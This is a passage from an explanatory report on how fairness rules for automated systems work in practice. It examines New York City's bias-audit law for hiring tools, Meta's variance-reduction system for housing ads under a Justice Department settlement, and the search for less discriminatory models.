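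The requirement to check combinations is a real strength, because it can expose disparities that separate figures for race and sex would miss.

No step requires a ratio to reach 0.8 or any other level. The department's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that employers need not take "any specific actions based on the results". One of the rule's examples is a tool that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". In that example, 12 of the 16 Hispanic men scored above the median, compared with 3 of the 12 Asian women. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.33. Under Local Law 144, the employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool.

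Other laws against discrimination still apply, and applicants keep their right to sue. A ratio of 0.33 would not break the audit law, but it could help a rejected applicant in court. The department refers complaints of discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

### Results from 116 audits

The city has no public collection of these audits, so researchers have had to search for them. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching the websites of employers, vendors and auditors. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for each tool and type of job as one audit. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

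In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone.

This is weaker evidence of bias than it may seem. Suppose a tool gives every applicant a 50% chance of selection, and 200 people from each of the 14 combinations of race and sex apply. Because the auditor compares every group with the one that has the highest selection rate, at least one ratio would fall below 0.8 by chance more than half the time. Comparisons by sex are less likely to produce a low ratio by chance because they involve only two groups, which are usually much larger. The rule does not require auditors to run a significance test.

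Auditors also calculated the ratio in different ways. The city's definition divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, so the ratio cannot exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits included a ratio above 1, because the auditor had divided by a different group's rate. This can make a low ratio look acceptable. If three groups have selection rates of 60%, 50% and 45%, the last group's ratio is 0.75 when the auditor divides by the highest rate but 0.90 when the auditor divides by the middle one.

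Some auditors and vendors announced a verdict on the tools, which the law did not require. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards, even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

### When applicants' race or sex is unknown

In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Several audits had more applicants with missing data than with known data. Missing answers can hide a disparity, as the previous section showed. The department forbids auditors from filling the gaps with inferred data, such as race inferred from names and addresses.

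Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing data could change each ratio. For a group a, let a_app be the number of known applicants and a_sel the number of those whom the tool selected. If x applicants have missing data, the group's true selection rate SR_a must lie in this range:

a_sel / (a_app + x) ≤ SR_a ≤ (a_sel + x) / (a_app + x)

The group's selection rate is lowest if all x people belong to it and the tool rejected them all, and highest if they all belong to it and the tool selected them all. Dividing these two bounds by the selection rate of the most selected group gives a range for the impact ratio.

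The department's rule includes an example that shows how much this can matter. A CV-screening tool assessed about 2,600 people whose sex and race were known and another 250 for whom one or both were unknown. The table assumes that both were unknown for all 250. Its last column uses the milder assumption that Gerchick and colleagues also tried, in which people with missing data have the same mix of races and sexes as everyone else:

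| Group | Known applicants selected | Published ratio | Range if all 250 belong to the group | Range if the group has its usual share of the 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 555 of 1,181 | 0.98 | 0.81 to 1.17 | 0.89 to 1.08 |
| Black applicants | 170 of 390 | 0.84 | 0.51 to 1.27 | 0.77 to 0.94 |
| Native American applicants | 18 of 41 | 0.85 | 0.12 to 1.78 | 0.77 to 0.95 |

The ratio for women stays above 0.8 even in the worst case, because the known data include so many women. The 250 people with missing data outnumber the known Native American applicants by six to one, so the wider range is almost useless for that group.

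In the published audits that gave the number of people with missing data, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if everyone with missing data belonged to the group in question. Under the milder assumption, 28% could have been below 0.8.

Even on the milder assumption, 28% of the published ratios could be below the four-fifths threshold once the missing people are counted. Neither the 28% nor the 70% is an estimate of how many tools are biased. The 28% still assumes that the tool rejected every missing member of the group, and Gerchick and colleagues doubt that people who leave the questions blank have the same racial mix as those who answer. The 70% is too pessimistic as an overall picture, because the same missing people cannot all be Black and all be Asian.

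Auditors could narrow the ranges with little extra work, because an employer that may not know an applicant's race still knows whether the tool selected that applicant. If the tool in the example selected 120 of the 250 people with missing data and rejected 130, then at worst all 130 rejected people were Black and none of the 120 selected people were. The selection rate for Black applicants would then be 170 of 520, and the possible range for their ratio would shrink from 0.51–1.27 to 0.63–1.10. Gerchick and colleagues recommend publishing selection rates for people with missing data, but the city requires only the number of such people.

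### Pooling data from several employers

The historical data in an audit can come from several employers that use the same tool, and those employers don't need to have been hiring for similar jobs. An employer may rely on such an audit if it gave the auditor its own data or has never used the tool.

Suppose two employers use the same CV program and a single auditor combines their figures:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
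|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 80 of 100 (80%) | 180 of 300 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Employer B | 90 of 300 (30%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 0.67 |
| Both together | 170 of 400 (42.5%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 1.00 |

Women are selected at a lower rate than men at both employers, and both ratios are below 0.8. At employer A the gap is 3.6 standard deviations. But in the pooled figures women are selected at a higher rate than men, and the lowest ratio is 0.85, for men. This happens because most of the women applied to employer A, which selects most of its applicants, while most of the men applied to employer B, which rejects most of them. The overall figures at Berkeley were misleading for the same reason, although there pooling created an apparent gap instead of hiding one.

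Both employers could publish the pooled table and comply with the law. A woman thinking of applying to employer B would read that the program selects women more often than men, even though her chance of selection there is two-thirds of a man's.

Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted the audit. They also found what appeared to be the same results in reports posted by different employers, including the airline JetBlue and the drug company Pfizer. Sharing an analysis this way can be legal, but applicants learn little from it about any one employer.

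The city has good reason to allow pooling, because an employer with 30 applicants a year can't calculate meaningful ratios for 14 groups. It could continue to allow pooling but require each employer to publish its own counts next to the pooled ones.

### Artificial test data

If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data instead. The department has not defined statistical significance for this purpose or set any standards for test data. It said it wanted to leave room for best practices to develop.

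Auditors used test data in 16% of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. In some cases, the auditor had randomly generated scores for made-up applicants. If every group's scores come from the same random range, about half of each group will exceed the median and every ratio will be close to 1, however the real tool scores applicants. Another set of test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

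The published summary must explain how the auditor obtained the test data, so a careful reader might notice that the tool was not tested on real people. But an applicant who looks only at the ratios could easily think it was.

Well-designed test data can be useful. For example, an auditor could run the CV program on pairs of realistic CVs that differ only in whether they include a career break for parental leave. This would test how the program treats such breaks, but it would not show how many of an employer's real applicants have them.

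### Scores above the median

The scoring rate has a different weakness, because few employers interview exactly the top half of their applicants. Suppose a tool scores 100 people from each of two groups, and the employer interviews the 20 people with the highest scores:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored above the median | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.00 |
| Reached the top 20 | 16 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 0.25 |

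The published ratio would be 1.00 for both groups, even though members of group 1 are four times as likely to get an interview. This can happen if many members of group 2 score only slightly above the median, which is high enough to count in the group's favor in the audit but too low to get an interview.

The result also depends on what the software displays. If the tool had labelled the top 20 people "recommended", the auditor could have treated the label as a classification and calculated a ratio of 0.25 from the same scores.

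Holistic AI, a company that later carried out the audits in a fifth of the reports Gerchick and colleagues collected, warned the city about a related problem in January 2023. Its comment in the rule's public record, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, said that score distributions with two peaks could make the scoring metric misleading. The department still kept the median as the basis for the metric.

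The metric can also make a tool look worse than it is in use. If 60 members of group 1 and 40 members of group 2 exceeded the median, the ratio would be 0.67, even if ten from each group reached the top 20. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors measure disparities across the whole range of scores. The most useful figure for an applicant would be the ratio at the employer's cut-off, which an auditor could calculate from the same data.

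### Small groups left out

An auditor may leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Auditors often left out Native Hawaiian, Pacific Islander and Native American applicants.

Ratios for very small groups are unreliable. In the rule's CV-screening example, the only ratio below 0.8 is for Native American women. The tool selected 7 of 17, and selecting one more would have raised their ratio from 0.79 to 0.90. They make up less than 1% of the applicants, so the auditor could have omitted the ratio.

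But a minimum number of people would be a better cutoff for excluding small groups than a minimum percentage. In an audit of 50,000 applicants, the auditor could leave out a group of 999 people, which is large enough for a reliable ratio. In the "culture fit" example, the auditor must include four Pacific Islander men because they are 2.4% of the 168 applicants.

The auditor must still explain the omission and publish the group's size and its selection or scoring rate. Someone who knows how can therefore compute the ratio, but most applicants probably won't.

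### Why silence is not proof of a violation

Few employers publish an audit at all. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues asked 155 students to act as job seekers and look for the documents that the law requires. The students checked 391 employers about five months after enforcement began and found audit reports from 18 (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

The figures don't show that about 95% of the employers were breaking the law. An employer may have no automated hiring tool, may give the tool's score too little weight for the law to apply, or may have notified applicants by email instead of on its website. But it may also never have heard of the law, or may have commissioned an audit and kept the results private. A job seeker looking at the employer's website can't tell which of these is the case.

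Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider cannot tell whether an employer that has published nothing is complying. To calculate a compliance rate, they would have needed to know how many of the 391 employers the law covered. The 18 reports would mean that 90% of covered employers had published an audit if the law covered 20, but 9% if it covered 200.

Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and have reasons to decide that it doesn't. Publishing a low ratio could give rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and every day of use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year and note that a discrimination case can cost much more. An employer could also lawfully avoid the audit by giving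 the tool's score slightly less weight, even if the score still had a large effect on who was hired.

This makes the published results hard to interpret. According to Gerchick and colleagues, 96% of the 386 ratios in Wright and colleagues' reports were above 0.8. Perhaps most tools treat groups similarly, but employers with bad results may not have published them. Nobody can tell how much each explanation contributes without seeing the unpublished results.

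The 96% is consistent with the finding that more than half of audits contain a low ratio, because a single audit can include many ratios. If each ratio independently had a 4% chance of being below 0.8, an audit with 23 ratios would have a 61% chance of containing at least one below 0.8.

### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of how the department enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called the enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

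The department had relied mainly on complaints and received few. Six months earlier, Vilda Vera Mayuga, then its commissioner, had told the Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and that the city had given it no new resources to make up for this when the law passed (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

A lack of complaints is poor evidence that employers are complying. An applicant who never receives a notice has no obvious way to learn that software scored her. People who wanted to complain also had trouble reaching the department. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's information and complaints line, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the right agency. One caller was told to complain to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.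 Their company, DCI Consulting Group, carries out bias audits under the law and so has an interest in how the city enforces it.

The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of auditors, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. These were unproven, and one company could have accounted for several of them. But the department's staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, so they quite likely missed some real violations.

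The choice of companies was also a problem. The department took the 32 names from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union about employers that had posted audits, so neither review looked for companies that used a tool and posted nothing. An employer that tried to comply and made a mistake was more likely to attract attention than one that ignored the law.

According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller found that the department was allowed to look for violations itself but rarely did. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative.

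The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training and record-keeping, and checks on whether employers renew their audits every year. It also agreed to consult the technology office and use more interviews and demonstrations of the tools.

The recommendations the department rejected could have mattered more. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. It cited limited resources, which is understandable, and said it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But it would probably have seen little evidence even if non-compliance were widespread, because it had mostly waited for complaints and reviewed only employers that had published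 audits.

### Changes in 2026

The 2023 rule was still in place in August 2026, when the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page continued to direct employers to it. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* requires a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees, but it does not change the bias audit.

Enforcement may become stricter under the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decision-making is one of its priorities. The firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. More inspections could identify employers that have wrongly decided the law does not cover them,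 but would not correct the pooled figures or the median-based metric, because the current rule allows both.

Local Law 144 defines the groups that an auditor must compare by the categories on the federal EEO-1 form, which the EEOC has proposed to abolish. If the EEOC does so, an employer could argue that the law no longer requires an auditor to compare any particular groups. The City Council could prevent this by writing the categories into the law itself.

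## Checking whether a met target helped people: Meta's housing ads

New York City makes employers publish impact ratios but doesn't set a level the ratios must reach. A 2022 settlement between the US Justice Department and Meta led to numerical targets for who sees housing ads. In 2024 an outside reviewer confirmed that Meta was meeting them. But when researchers bought ads to test Meta's system, the system evened out the racial mix of viewers and also reduced the number of people the ads reached.

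### From a legal duty to a settlement

The Fair Housing Act forbids housing discrimination, including in advertisements, based on race, colour, religion, sex, disability, familial status (such as having children) or national origin. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), federal housing officials filed a complaint against Meta in August 2018 and a formal charge in March 2019. The Justice Department sued on 21 June 2022 and settled the same day. Meta denied wrongdoing and paid a $115,054 penalty, the maximum available at the time.

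The lawsuit concerned two stages of advertising. In targeting, the advertiser chooses an audience, such as all adults within 15 miles of a city. In delivery, Meta's software decides which members of that audience see the ad. The settlement dealt with targeting mainly through bans, such as one on offering housing advertisers a tool that found users similar to their existing customers. A ban would not work for delivery, because any system has to show an ad to some people and not others. The two sides therefore needed a way to measure how uneven delivery was.

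Meta and the US Justice Department agreed to measure disparities in who saw housing ads only by sex and by estimated race or ethnicity. Meta could therefore meet every target even if its software rarely showed housing ads to parents or disabled people, whom the Fair Housing Act also protects.

The settlement left the targets to be set later. Meta had to report to the department every month on how its new system was performing, and the agreement would lapse if the two sides could not agree on targets by the end of 2022. After a short extension, they reached agreement on 6 January 2023. Like California's 80%, the targets were negotiated, and neither side had to decide how uneven delivery must be before it counts as discrimination.

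### How delivery becomes uneven

Meta runs an auction each time it can show a user an ad. Each ad's value in the auction is the advertiser's bid multiplied by the estimated chance that the user will respond, plus a score for the ad's quality.

Suppose a letting agent bids $4 per click to advertise flats to both men and women. Meta's software estimates that one man has a 2.5% chance of clicking and one woman a 1.5% chance. It multiplies the bid by each chance and adds 2 cents for the ad's quality, which values the ad at 12 cents for the man and 8 cents for the woman. If the best rival ad is worth 10 cents for both, the man sees the ad for flats and the woman sees the rival ad, even though the agent didn't ask to favour men.

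Meta calls the resulting imbalance "variance", though it is not what statisticians mean by the word. For each ad, Meta compares two figures for every group:

- The eligible ratio is the group's share of all the ads, from any advertiser, that the eligible audience saw in the last 30 days. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and saw at least one ad in that time.
- The delivery ratio is the group's share of this ad's impressions. An impression is one display of an ad to one user.

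Variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

The sum covers either men and women, or Black, Hispanic, white and all other users. Meta takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and postcodes.

Suppose the agent's eligible audience contains 10,000 men, who saw an average of 200 ads each in the last 30 days, and 10,000 women, who saw an average of 300. The eligible ratio is 40% for men and 60% for women, because women saw 3 million of the 5 million ads. The ad for flats receives 2,000 impressions, 1,100 of them (55%) from men. Its variance is ½ × (|0.40 − 0.55| + |0.60 − 0.45|), or 15%. Meta would have to move 300 impressions (15%) from men to women to bring the variance to zero.

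Weighting users by how many ads they see makes some sense, since Meta can show an ad only to people who are using its apps. Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023) defend the baseline in Meta's own paper on the system, *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, arguing that Meta already restricts targeting and that its ranking software does not affect who is eligible to see an ad. But the baseline also takes the advertiser's choice of area as given. If a landlord advertises only around a mostly white suburb, the people who see the ad will be mostly white even when the variance is zero.

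### The targets

Meta did not have to bring every ad below a fixed variance. It had to do so for a set percentage of housing ads, which the parties called coverage. A letter to the court from the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) gives targets that rose in three stages during 2023. The table shows the final ones next to Meta's results for May to August 2024, from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024):

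| Share of housing ads with | Target, ads with over 1,000 impressions | Result | Target, ads with at least 300 impressions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance by sex of 10% or less | 91.7% | 95.1% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Variance by sex of 5% or less | 84.5% | 89.0% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| Variance by race of 10% or less | 81.0% | 85.5% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| Variance by race of 5% or less | 61.0% | 68.8% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

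A variance of 10% can be a large loss for a small group. Suppose Black users have an eligible ratio of 20% but receive 10% of an ad's impressions, while every other group gains in proportion. The variance is 10%, so the ad passes. But Black users received half of their eligible share and everyone else received 1.125 times theirs, a ratio of 0.44, far below four-fifths. If a group's eligible ratio were 8%, Meta could show it none of the impressions and the ad would still pass. The 5% targets limit this, but for race, they apply to only about three in five ads.

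### How the system adjusts bids

Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) changes the advertiser's bid in the auction. As Timmaraju and colleagues describe it, the system works like this:

1. After each batch of impressions, Meta counts them by sex and estimated race. It adds random noise to the counts to protect users' privacy, and works out which groups have seen the ad too rarely or too often.
2. When a user is about to see an ad, the system receives those results and a numerical summary of the user's past activity. The summary does not directly include the user's sex or race.
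3. One machine-learning model votes on whether to raise the bid to improve the balance by sex, and another votes on the balance by race. The system raises the bid only if both vote to do so.
4. Otherwise it leaves the bid alone or, in a second version, lowers it.
5. The auction goes ahead with the new bid, and Meta adds any impression to the counts.

In the example, multiplying the bid by 1.5 for the woman would raise the value of the ad from 8 to 11 cents, enough to beat the rival. Multiplying it by 0.7 for the man would lower the value from 12 to 9 cents, so he would no longer see the ad for the flats.

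The models never receive a user's sex or race, but they can work only if the summary of past activity is related to both. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that if the system achieves its goal, the effect is the same as if it had used sex and race directly.

Meta tried both versions on live ads for two weeks. The version that only raised bids cut the share of ads over the 10% limit by 54% for sex and 30% for race. The version that also lowered bids cut it by 76% and 54%. If 20 ads in 100 had been over the limit for sex, a 76% cut would leave about five. Timmaraju and colleagues treat the second version as more promising, and it did score better on their metric. But it did so by making some people less likely to see housing ads, which is the kind of shortcut Goodhart's law predicts.

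### What the reviewer could see

Meta proposed the consulting firm Guidehouse as the independent reviewer and paid its fees, and the Justice Department consented. For each housing ad, Guidehouse received totals by group for the eligible audience and for the ad's actual impressions, along with the variance Meta had calculated. It recalculated the variances and the coverage, and its results matched Meta's. This shows that Meta did the arithmetic correctly, but an error in the totals would have affected both calculations equally.

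Guidehouse also tested the method on artificial data. It found that coverage was sensitive to how certain Meta had to be before assigning someone a race, and that the privacy noise could make variance look smaller for ads with few impressions. It concluded that neither problem changed its verdict for the period.

The settlement entitled the reviewer, Guidehouse, to the information it needed to verify the targets. Because the targets concerned only the mix of impressions, Guidehouse did not need to know how much advertisers paid or how many different people saw each ad, and it received no cost data. It could have confirmed full compliance even if the number of people who saw housing ads had fallen by half.

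Both parties described the system as a success. In the U.S. Department of Justice's January 2023 press release, *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, the US attorney in the case said that the resolution "sets a new standard for addressing discrimination through machine learning". The department had concluded that the system would substantially reduce variance. Timmaraju and colleagues reported a significant improvement in their fairness metric. These statements are accurate in the limited sense that variance did fall.

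### Impressions, people and large ads

In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) found three ways Meta could meet the targets without giving more people access to housing ads.

One way Meta could meet the target without reaching men and women equally is to show an ad repeatedly to the same people. If men and women each make up half of the eligible audience, and 100 men see an ad once each while one woman sees it 100 times, both groups have the same number of impressions. The variance, which is the gap between a group's share of the eligible audience and its share of impressions, is then zero. Measured by reach, the number of different people who saw the ad, the variance would be 49%. Imana and colleagues recommend that regulators use reach instead.

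Reach counts someone who saw an ad once the same as someone who saw it five times, even though people often scroll past an ad the first time. If 500 men see an ad five times each and 500 women see it once each, the variance is zero by reach but 33% by impressions, and the men are more likely to have noticed the ad. Meta already reports both figures to advertisers, so a settlement could set targets for both. Neither figure measures whether anyone found a home, but reach is closer to what the Act protects, because people can't respond to an ad they have never seen.

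Meta could also meet the targets without changing how it delivers its largest ads, because an ad with a million impressions counts the same as an ad with 1,001. Imana and colleagues estimated the share of impressions this could leave out, using about 33,000 American political ads, a category for which Meta publishes spending and impressions. The ads had 1.3 billion impressions, most of them from a few large campaigns. The 81% target for race lets Meta leave out 19% of ads. In this sample, the largest 19% had 78.9% of all impressions, whereas a random 19% would have about 19%. The 61% target for a variance of 5% or less lets Meta leave out 39% of ads, and the largest 39% had 90.3% of impressions.

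This is a worst case, and Imana and colleagues do not claim that Meta did this. Housing ads may vary less in size than political ones. Large ads may also be easier to balance, since the system has more time to correct them, and Meta's coverage was slightly higher for ads with over 1,000 impressions than for the wider set. Guidehouse had the number of impressions for every ad, so it could have checked by calculating the share of impressions, as well as the share of ads, that came within each limit.

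### Levelling down

The targets also allow Meta to close a gap by showing an ad to fewer people from the group that sees it more, without showing it to anyone else. This is called levelling down. Suppose men and women each make up half of the eligible audience, and everyone who sees the ad sees it once:

| | Men reached | Women reached | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 600 | 400 | 10% |
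| Levelling down | 400 | 400 | 0% |
| Redistribution | 500 | 500 | 0% |
| Levelling up | 600 | 600 | 0% |

All three changes bring the variance to zero, because the formula uses only each group's share of the total. In the second row, 200 men lose the chance to see the ad and no woman gains one.

Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that this problem affects much of the field. Most fairness methods aim to shrink a gap between groups while keeping the system as accurate as possible overall. Often the easiest way to do this is to make the system worse for the group it serves best, and sometimes it becomes worse for every group. Suppose software finds 90% of melanomas on light skin and 70% on dark skin. The developer could close the gap by lowering the first figure to 70%. The software would then miss another 20 of every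 100 melanomas on light skin and find no more on dark skin.

American law has sometimes allowed this kind of equality, in which everyone loses the benefit. In *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), the Supreme Court allowed Jackson, Mississippi, to close its public pools to Black and white residents alike after courts had ordered the city to desegregate them.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell propose setting a minimum level of performance for each group instead of limiting the gap between groups. If the melanoma software had to find at least 85% of cancers on every skin type, the developer could comply only by improving its results on dark skin. They accept that levelling down might sometimes be justified, but argue that developers rarely measure or report enough to justify it.

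Anti-discrimination rules are often supposed to take something from the group that has more. If an employer with ten jobs stops favouring men, some men who would have been hired will lose out, and that should not count as a defect of the rule. Likewise, if a landlord's budget is fixed, showing the ad to more women means showing it to fewer men. This is a good reason to accept the men's loss in the third row of the table, but not in the second, where women gain nothing from it. To tell the two cases apart, a regulator needs to know how many people in each group saw the ad before and after the change.

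A minimum for each group would also be harder to set for ads than for cancer software. Missing fewer cancers is always better, but showing more housing ads means showing fewer ads for something else, and somebody has to pay for them. Imana and colleagues suggest requiring that total impressions not fall when the system is on, and having Meta bear part of the cost. That requirement would still let Meta show the same number of ads to fewer people, so it should also cover reach.

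### A test with 36 pairs of ads

Imana and colleagues ran the same ads with and without the system to see what it did in practice. They inferred from public statements that Meta switches the system on when an advertiser labels an ad as housing. Meta requires that label for real housing ads, so the researchers used non-housing ads and labelled one copy of each as housing.

The researchers chose six ads: one for a hair product, one for golf, two for universities, one for insurance and one for financial services. They ran each ad on three audiences, once to measure sex and once to measure race, which made 36 pairs. Each audience came from a list of 30,000 North Carolina voters with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Each copy of an ad ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget and received about 1,500 impressions on average.

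Without the system, variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs used to measure it. With the system, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15 of them. Variance by sex was already below 5% without the system in 15 of the other 18 pairs, so there was less to correct.

Across all 36 pairs, the system reduced average reach by 9.82% and raised the average cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.02%. An advertiser who had reached 1,000 people for $20 would reach about 900 for the same money.

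A fall in total reach does not by itself prove levelling down. Suppose it costs 1 cent to reach a man and 1.5 cents to reach a woman, and a $20 budget reaches 1,400 men and 400 women. If the same budget were spent to reach equal numbers, it would reach 800 of each. Total reach would fall by 11%, but twice as many women would see the ad, and many people would consider that a fair exchange.

The figures for each group are stronger evidence, and Imana and colleagues discuss them in detail for the hair-product ad. In four of its six pairs, both groups saw less of the ad when the system was on. In a fifth, one group's exposure fell a lot without a matching rise for the other. This is levelling down, though six pairs for one ad cannot show how often it happens to housing ads. Because the ad had mostly reached women and Black users, they were the groups whose exposure the system was designed to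 reduce.

The experiment has other limits. Its campaigns were small and short, and Meta may balance a month-long campaign at a lower cost. The researchers picked ads that they expected to reach one group more than others, so real housing ads may need less correction. The two copies of each ad ran on different audiences to keep them from bidding against each other, so competition from other advertisers could explain some of the differences between the copies.

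The researchers also had to estimate the eligible ratio, because Meta does not publish it. They used the average delivery ratio of the ads that had run with the system on, which was 42% Black and 58% white. This risks being circular, since ads are bound to be fairly close to their own average. As a check, they estimated the racial makeup of the voters on their lists whom Meta had matched to accounts, which was 43% Black and 57% white. The close match makes the variance result much more convincing. The results for reach and cost do not depend on the estimate.

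### Ads without a binding target

Meta had voluntarily extended the system to ads for jobs and credit, for which the settlement set no targets, so Imana and colleagues ran the hair-product ad again with those labels. Without the system, Black users received 60% to 65% of the ad's impressions. They received 43% to 44% when the researchers labelled it as a housing ad, and 55% to 60% when they labelled it as a job or credit ad. With the job and credit labels, variance stayed above the 10% limit for housing ads.

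This comparison involves one ad and three audiences, but it is good evidence for binding targets. Meta had the same technology for all three kinds of ad, yet it corrected delivery far more for housing ads, the only kind the settlement set targets for. A regulator that dropped the targets because of their flaws could easily end up with less even delivery and no improvement in reach.

### Splitting the budget

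Imana and colleagues also tried a much simpler method. They divided the $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, aimed separately at white men, white women, Black men and Black women. They compared the combined results with those of a single $20 campaign that used Meta's system, again in 36 pairs.

In the vast majority of comparisons, splitting the budget reached more people in each of the four groups examined (Black users, white users, women and men). It also cost less per person. A likely reason is that each small campaign could bid on the cheapest impressions within its own group, while Meta's system had to outbid rivals for particular users and give up others it could have reached cheaply.

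The result suggests that much of the lost reach came from Meta's design rather than from the goal of balanced delivery. But equal budgets do not guarantee equal impressions, because some groups cost more to reach. Balancing delivery across more characteristics would also quickly increase the number of campaigns, leaving very little money for each.

Advertisers could not easily do this themselves either. Most don't know the race of their audience, and the settlement barred Meta from offering housing advertisers options that describe protected groups. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could divide the budget for them, using the estimates of race it already makes. Separate budgets would be easier to understand than a machine-learning model that adjusts bids, but because they explicitly depend on race, they would be more vulnerable in court to a claim of intentional discrimination.

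### The end of the settlement

The settlement's term ran until 27 June 2026. It does not require Meta to run the system, meet the targets or pay for a reviewer after that date. The U.S. Department of Justice's web page on the case, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, was last updated in January 2025 and lists five reports by Guidehouse, the latest from autumn 2024.

Meta's protection from government claims did not depend on meeting the targets. Once the system was in use, the United States permanently gave up its existing Fair Housing Act claims over the conduct in the lawsuit. It also promised not to sue over the same matters during the agreement's term. If Meta missed its targets in two reporting periods in a row, the parties could begin a dispute procedure that might end in court. The government is now free to sue over how Meta has delivered housing ads since June 2022, but a lawsuit that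 relied on disparate impact would go against the executive order of April 2025. People who believe Meta's ad delivery harmed them were never bound by the agreement and can still bring their own claims.

Some of the changes have outlasted the settlement's term. *Provision record* (2026), from ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms of service, shows that on 9 July 2026 Meta still required American advertisers to label housing, employment and financial ads and to use restricted targeting for them. The rule does not show whether, or by how much, Meta still adjusts bids for housing ads. If Meta now treats housing ads as it treated job and credit ads in the experiment, variance will have risen again, and the settlement no longer requires a reviewer to report it.

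## Searching for a less discriminatory model

Imana and colleagues split an ad budget between groups and, in most of their comparisons, reached more people than Meta's own system did. An alternative like that can decide an American discrimination case, because a firm that has justified a practice can still lose if it refuses a less discriminatory one that serves the same purpose. When the practice is a machine-learning model, the alternative may be another version of it, and a developer can train thousands of versions and compare them.

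### Why equally accurate models differ

Two models can make the same number of mistakes but about different people. *Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) gave this phenomenon its name. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. If the best possible model is wrong about one person in a group of ten, there can be ten equally accurate models, each wrong about a different person. With ten mistakes among 100 people, there are about 17 trillion combinations, although a developer could reach only a small fraction of them by training models on real data.

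The mistakes can also fall unevenly on different groups. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and half of each group would do it well. Two programs each make 40 mistakes, so both are 80% accurate:

| | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable men selected | 20 | 10 |
| Suitable men rejected | 0 | 10 |
| Unsuitable women selected | 0 | 10 |
| Suitable women rejected | 20 | 10 |
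| Total selected | 70 men, 30 women | 50 men, 50 women |
| Impact ratio for women | 0.43 | 1.00 |

An employer that looked only at accuracy would have no reason to prefer either program. The one it gets may depend on details such as the order of the training data or which past cases the developer set aside for testing.

Black and colleagues conclude that when a model has a disparate impact, a less discriminatory model with the same performance almost always exists. The exception is a perfect model, which selects exactly the people who would do well. If 50% of the men and 40% of the women would do well, its impact ratio is 0.8 and no equally accurate model can improve on it. But if a model makes even a few mistakes, an equally accurate one could have a better ratio. If women are 20% of applicants, a model could select half of each sex by wrongly selecting 10% of the women, or 2% of all applicants.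 A model that is wrong about 20% of applicants makes far more mistakes than this requires. Whether a developer could find the less discriminatory model is less certain, since nobody knows in advance which applicants will do well.

### How a search works

If the employer with the CV program wanted to look for an alternative, the search would go like this:

1. The employer chooses a measure of how well the program serves its business, such as the accuracy of its predictions about job performance. It also decides how much of this it would give up for a smaller disparity.
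2. The developer trains many candidates by changing the inputs, the settings that control training (called hyperparameters) or the random numbers that training starts from.
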